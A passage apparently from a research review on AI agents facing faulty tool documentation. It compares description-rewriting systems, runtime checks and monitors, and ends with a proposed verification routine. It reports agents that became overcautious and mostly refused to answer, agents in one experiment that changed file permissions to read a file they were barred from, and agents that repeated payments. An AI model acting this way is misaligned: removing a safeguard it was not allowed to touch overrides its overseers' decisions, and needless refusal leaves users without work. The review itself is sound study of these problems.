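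More recent systems learn from complete tasks. DRAFT tests each tool alone, so it can miss problems that appear only when an agent combines several tools. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built ToolObserver, in which an agent attempts real tasks and an editor model uses the record of those attempts to rewrite the tool descriptions. They tested it on tools whose descriptions they had removed or cut down. The table shows GPT-5's results on tasks where the editor could study practice attempts first.

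| Task | Little or no description | After ToolObserver | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best chess program for each stage of a game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Finding obscure facts with nine specialised search tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, with a general search tool added | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

ToolObserver did better on simple function calls. Agents that knew what a function did but not what inputs it took never succeeded at first. ToolObserver raised their success rate to 86%, compared with 95% when agents had the correct documentation. It also used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than a method that explored every tool in advance.

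These experiments are only indirect evidence about documentation errors, because the descriptions were incomplete, not false. An agent that has to experiment when it has no description may see no reason to when it has a confidently worded but false one. For the chess and search tasks, Hallinan and colleagues also gave the editor the correct answers or a score for each attempt.

In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a test of whether each rewrite helps. DocsChisel collects an agent's failed attempts, compares them with the right answers, and has a model identify which part of a tool's description caused the failure. It then adds, removes or rewrites that part, always starting from the original text so that errors don't build up. A new description remains a candidate only if the agent does at least as well with it as with the original on a separate set of requests. It also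 records any task that used to succeed and now fails, and uses this record in the next round.

On 74 tools, DocsChisel nearly doubled agents' completion rate on new tasks, and it beat DRAFT in every setting. DocsChisel took 12.65 minutes per tool, compared with 2.26 for DRAFT. The result depended heavily on which model rewrote the descriptions. In data-analysis tasks, the same agent succeeded 56% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5's descriptions, but only 21% with GPT-4o's. The separate set had only 207 requests for all 74 tools, so for many tools the choice between versions must have been based on only a few attempts.

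DocsChisel also selects for usefulness rather than truth. Lu and colleagues found that removing the marks that show which inputs are optional lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Haiku's by 7.5 percentage points. A system that optimises a description for Haiku might therefore delete correct information. If people and several different agents share a manual, it would be better to correct only what a check has shown to be false.

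DocsChisel also requires correct answers. To repair the payment manual this way, someone would have to supply examples of correct refunds, and that person could probably fix the line about dollars directly.

### The costs of checking everything

Even when checks work this well, the time they take is one reason for an agent not to check every line it reads. SilentGuard makes no extra calls to a model, but it roughly doubled the length of a faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the tokens. Runs with the judge took 47.2 seconds. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, while the agent it watched took about 11 steps. Dip and colleagues found that stopping at the first failed relation would cut the extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3. Correct results would still need all 5.2, and most results in ordinary use are correct.

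False alarms are a larger problem. The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. If 5% of results are wrong, only about 24% of its flags will be genuine. Whether such a detector does more good than harm depends on what the agent does after an alarm. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the overall error rate:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × [(1 − γ)ε + γβ] + ρ × [(1 − α)β + αζ]

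Here ρ is the share of passages that are wrong, γ is the detector's false alarm rate and α is its miss rate. The agent's error rate is ε when the passage is correct and there is no alarm, ζ when the passage is wrong and the detector misses it, and β after any alarm.

The check in the payment example contradicts 5% of correct lines and misses 10% of wrong ones. If 5% of lines are wrong, ε is 2% and ζ is 90%, an agent without the check makes mistakes 6.4% of the time. Adding the check lowers this to 3.2% if the agent gets only 10% of its answers wrong after an alarm (β = 10%). If it gets half of them wrong, the error rate is 6.9%, slightly worse than without the check. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why responding sensibly to a conflict matters as much as detecting it.

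An agent can also become too cautious to be useful. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers on tasks with a fault fell from 70.2% to 4.5%. But correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. If 5% of calls have a silent fault, a wrong answer would have to be about 20 times as bad as a missing one for this instruction to be worthwhile. SilentGuard ran the same kind of check in the harness and lost no correct answers.

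Some checks also change the system they test. A simple way to catch a temporary fault is to send every request twice and keep the second reply. On faults that affected only the first call, this method completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But agents using the method repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. With the refund program, that could mean paying customers twice. DRAFT's trial calls carry the same risk, because trying out a refund tool on a live service means issuing refunds.

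A persistent agent may also remove a safeguard to get an answer. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents could change the permissions on a file they weren't allowed to read. DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Kaynar and colleagues counted changing the permissions as recovery, but on a real system someone may have locked the file on purpose.

Even a check that only reads data can go wrong on a live service, because the data may change between the request and the check. In the test with the wrong date format, SilentGuard missed seven wrong answers, four of them because the total had changed slightly in between, which made the filter appear to work.

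### A routine assembled from the tested parts

The following routine combines the designs above with results from earlier sections. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Classify the line by asking what its owner would change if it didn't match what the agent observes. If the owner would change the behaviour, the line is a rule, and the agent should follow it or ask. If the owner would correct the line, the agent should continue with the next step.
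2. Estimate the stakes, including how often the agent will use the line, whether an error would be visible, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Choose a check that would come out differently if the line were false, doesn't depend on the document, and changes nothing. The agent could look up a past order for which the shop has its own receipt.
4. Write down what each possibility predicts, then run the check and compare. A result that fits neither prediction leaves the question open.
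5. If the check contradicts the line, stop using the line and tell the user what the document said, what the check returned and what the agent did about it. If the question is still open, say so instead of guessing.
6. Propose a correction to the document, with the evidence and the date, for the owner to approve.

Step 4 has the best support. Gogleva and colleagues' models were good at comparing results with predictions, but only when the researchers supplied the predictions. When a prediction is an exact number, the harness can make the comparison instead of the model, and the SilentGuard results suggest this is safer.

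There is also good evidence for step 5. Xu and Wu's extra sentence about following the code made Codex report conflicts in every run. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers after a warning.

The evidence for step 3 is weaker. The judge helped little without the extra queries, so an agent needs new evidence, not just a second opinion on the old. But SilentGuard's queries went to the same service as the original request, and none of these experiments compared independent checks of a document with dependent ones. Agents may need little instruction to use a good check, since Claude Opus 5 used a reliable lookup tool every time it had one. Editing models' activations to make them less deferential, as Kumar and Chopra did, wouldn't replace this step, because a sceptical model still has to find out what is true.

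No one has directly tested step 1. Xu and Wu's sentence instructs agents to side with the code every time, so it doesn't test whether they can tell descriptions from rules. Only Chu and Huang have tested step 2, and they gave the models every number in the formula for the value of a check.

For step 6, DocsChisel shows that rewritten descriptions can help agents when the right answers are known. None of these studies let agents correct honest mistakes in a shared instruction file and then measured how later agents performed. The owner's approval matters because agents' edits to documentation often contain errors, and a wrong correction would mislead every agent that later reads the file.
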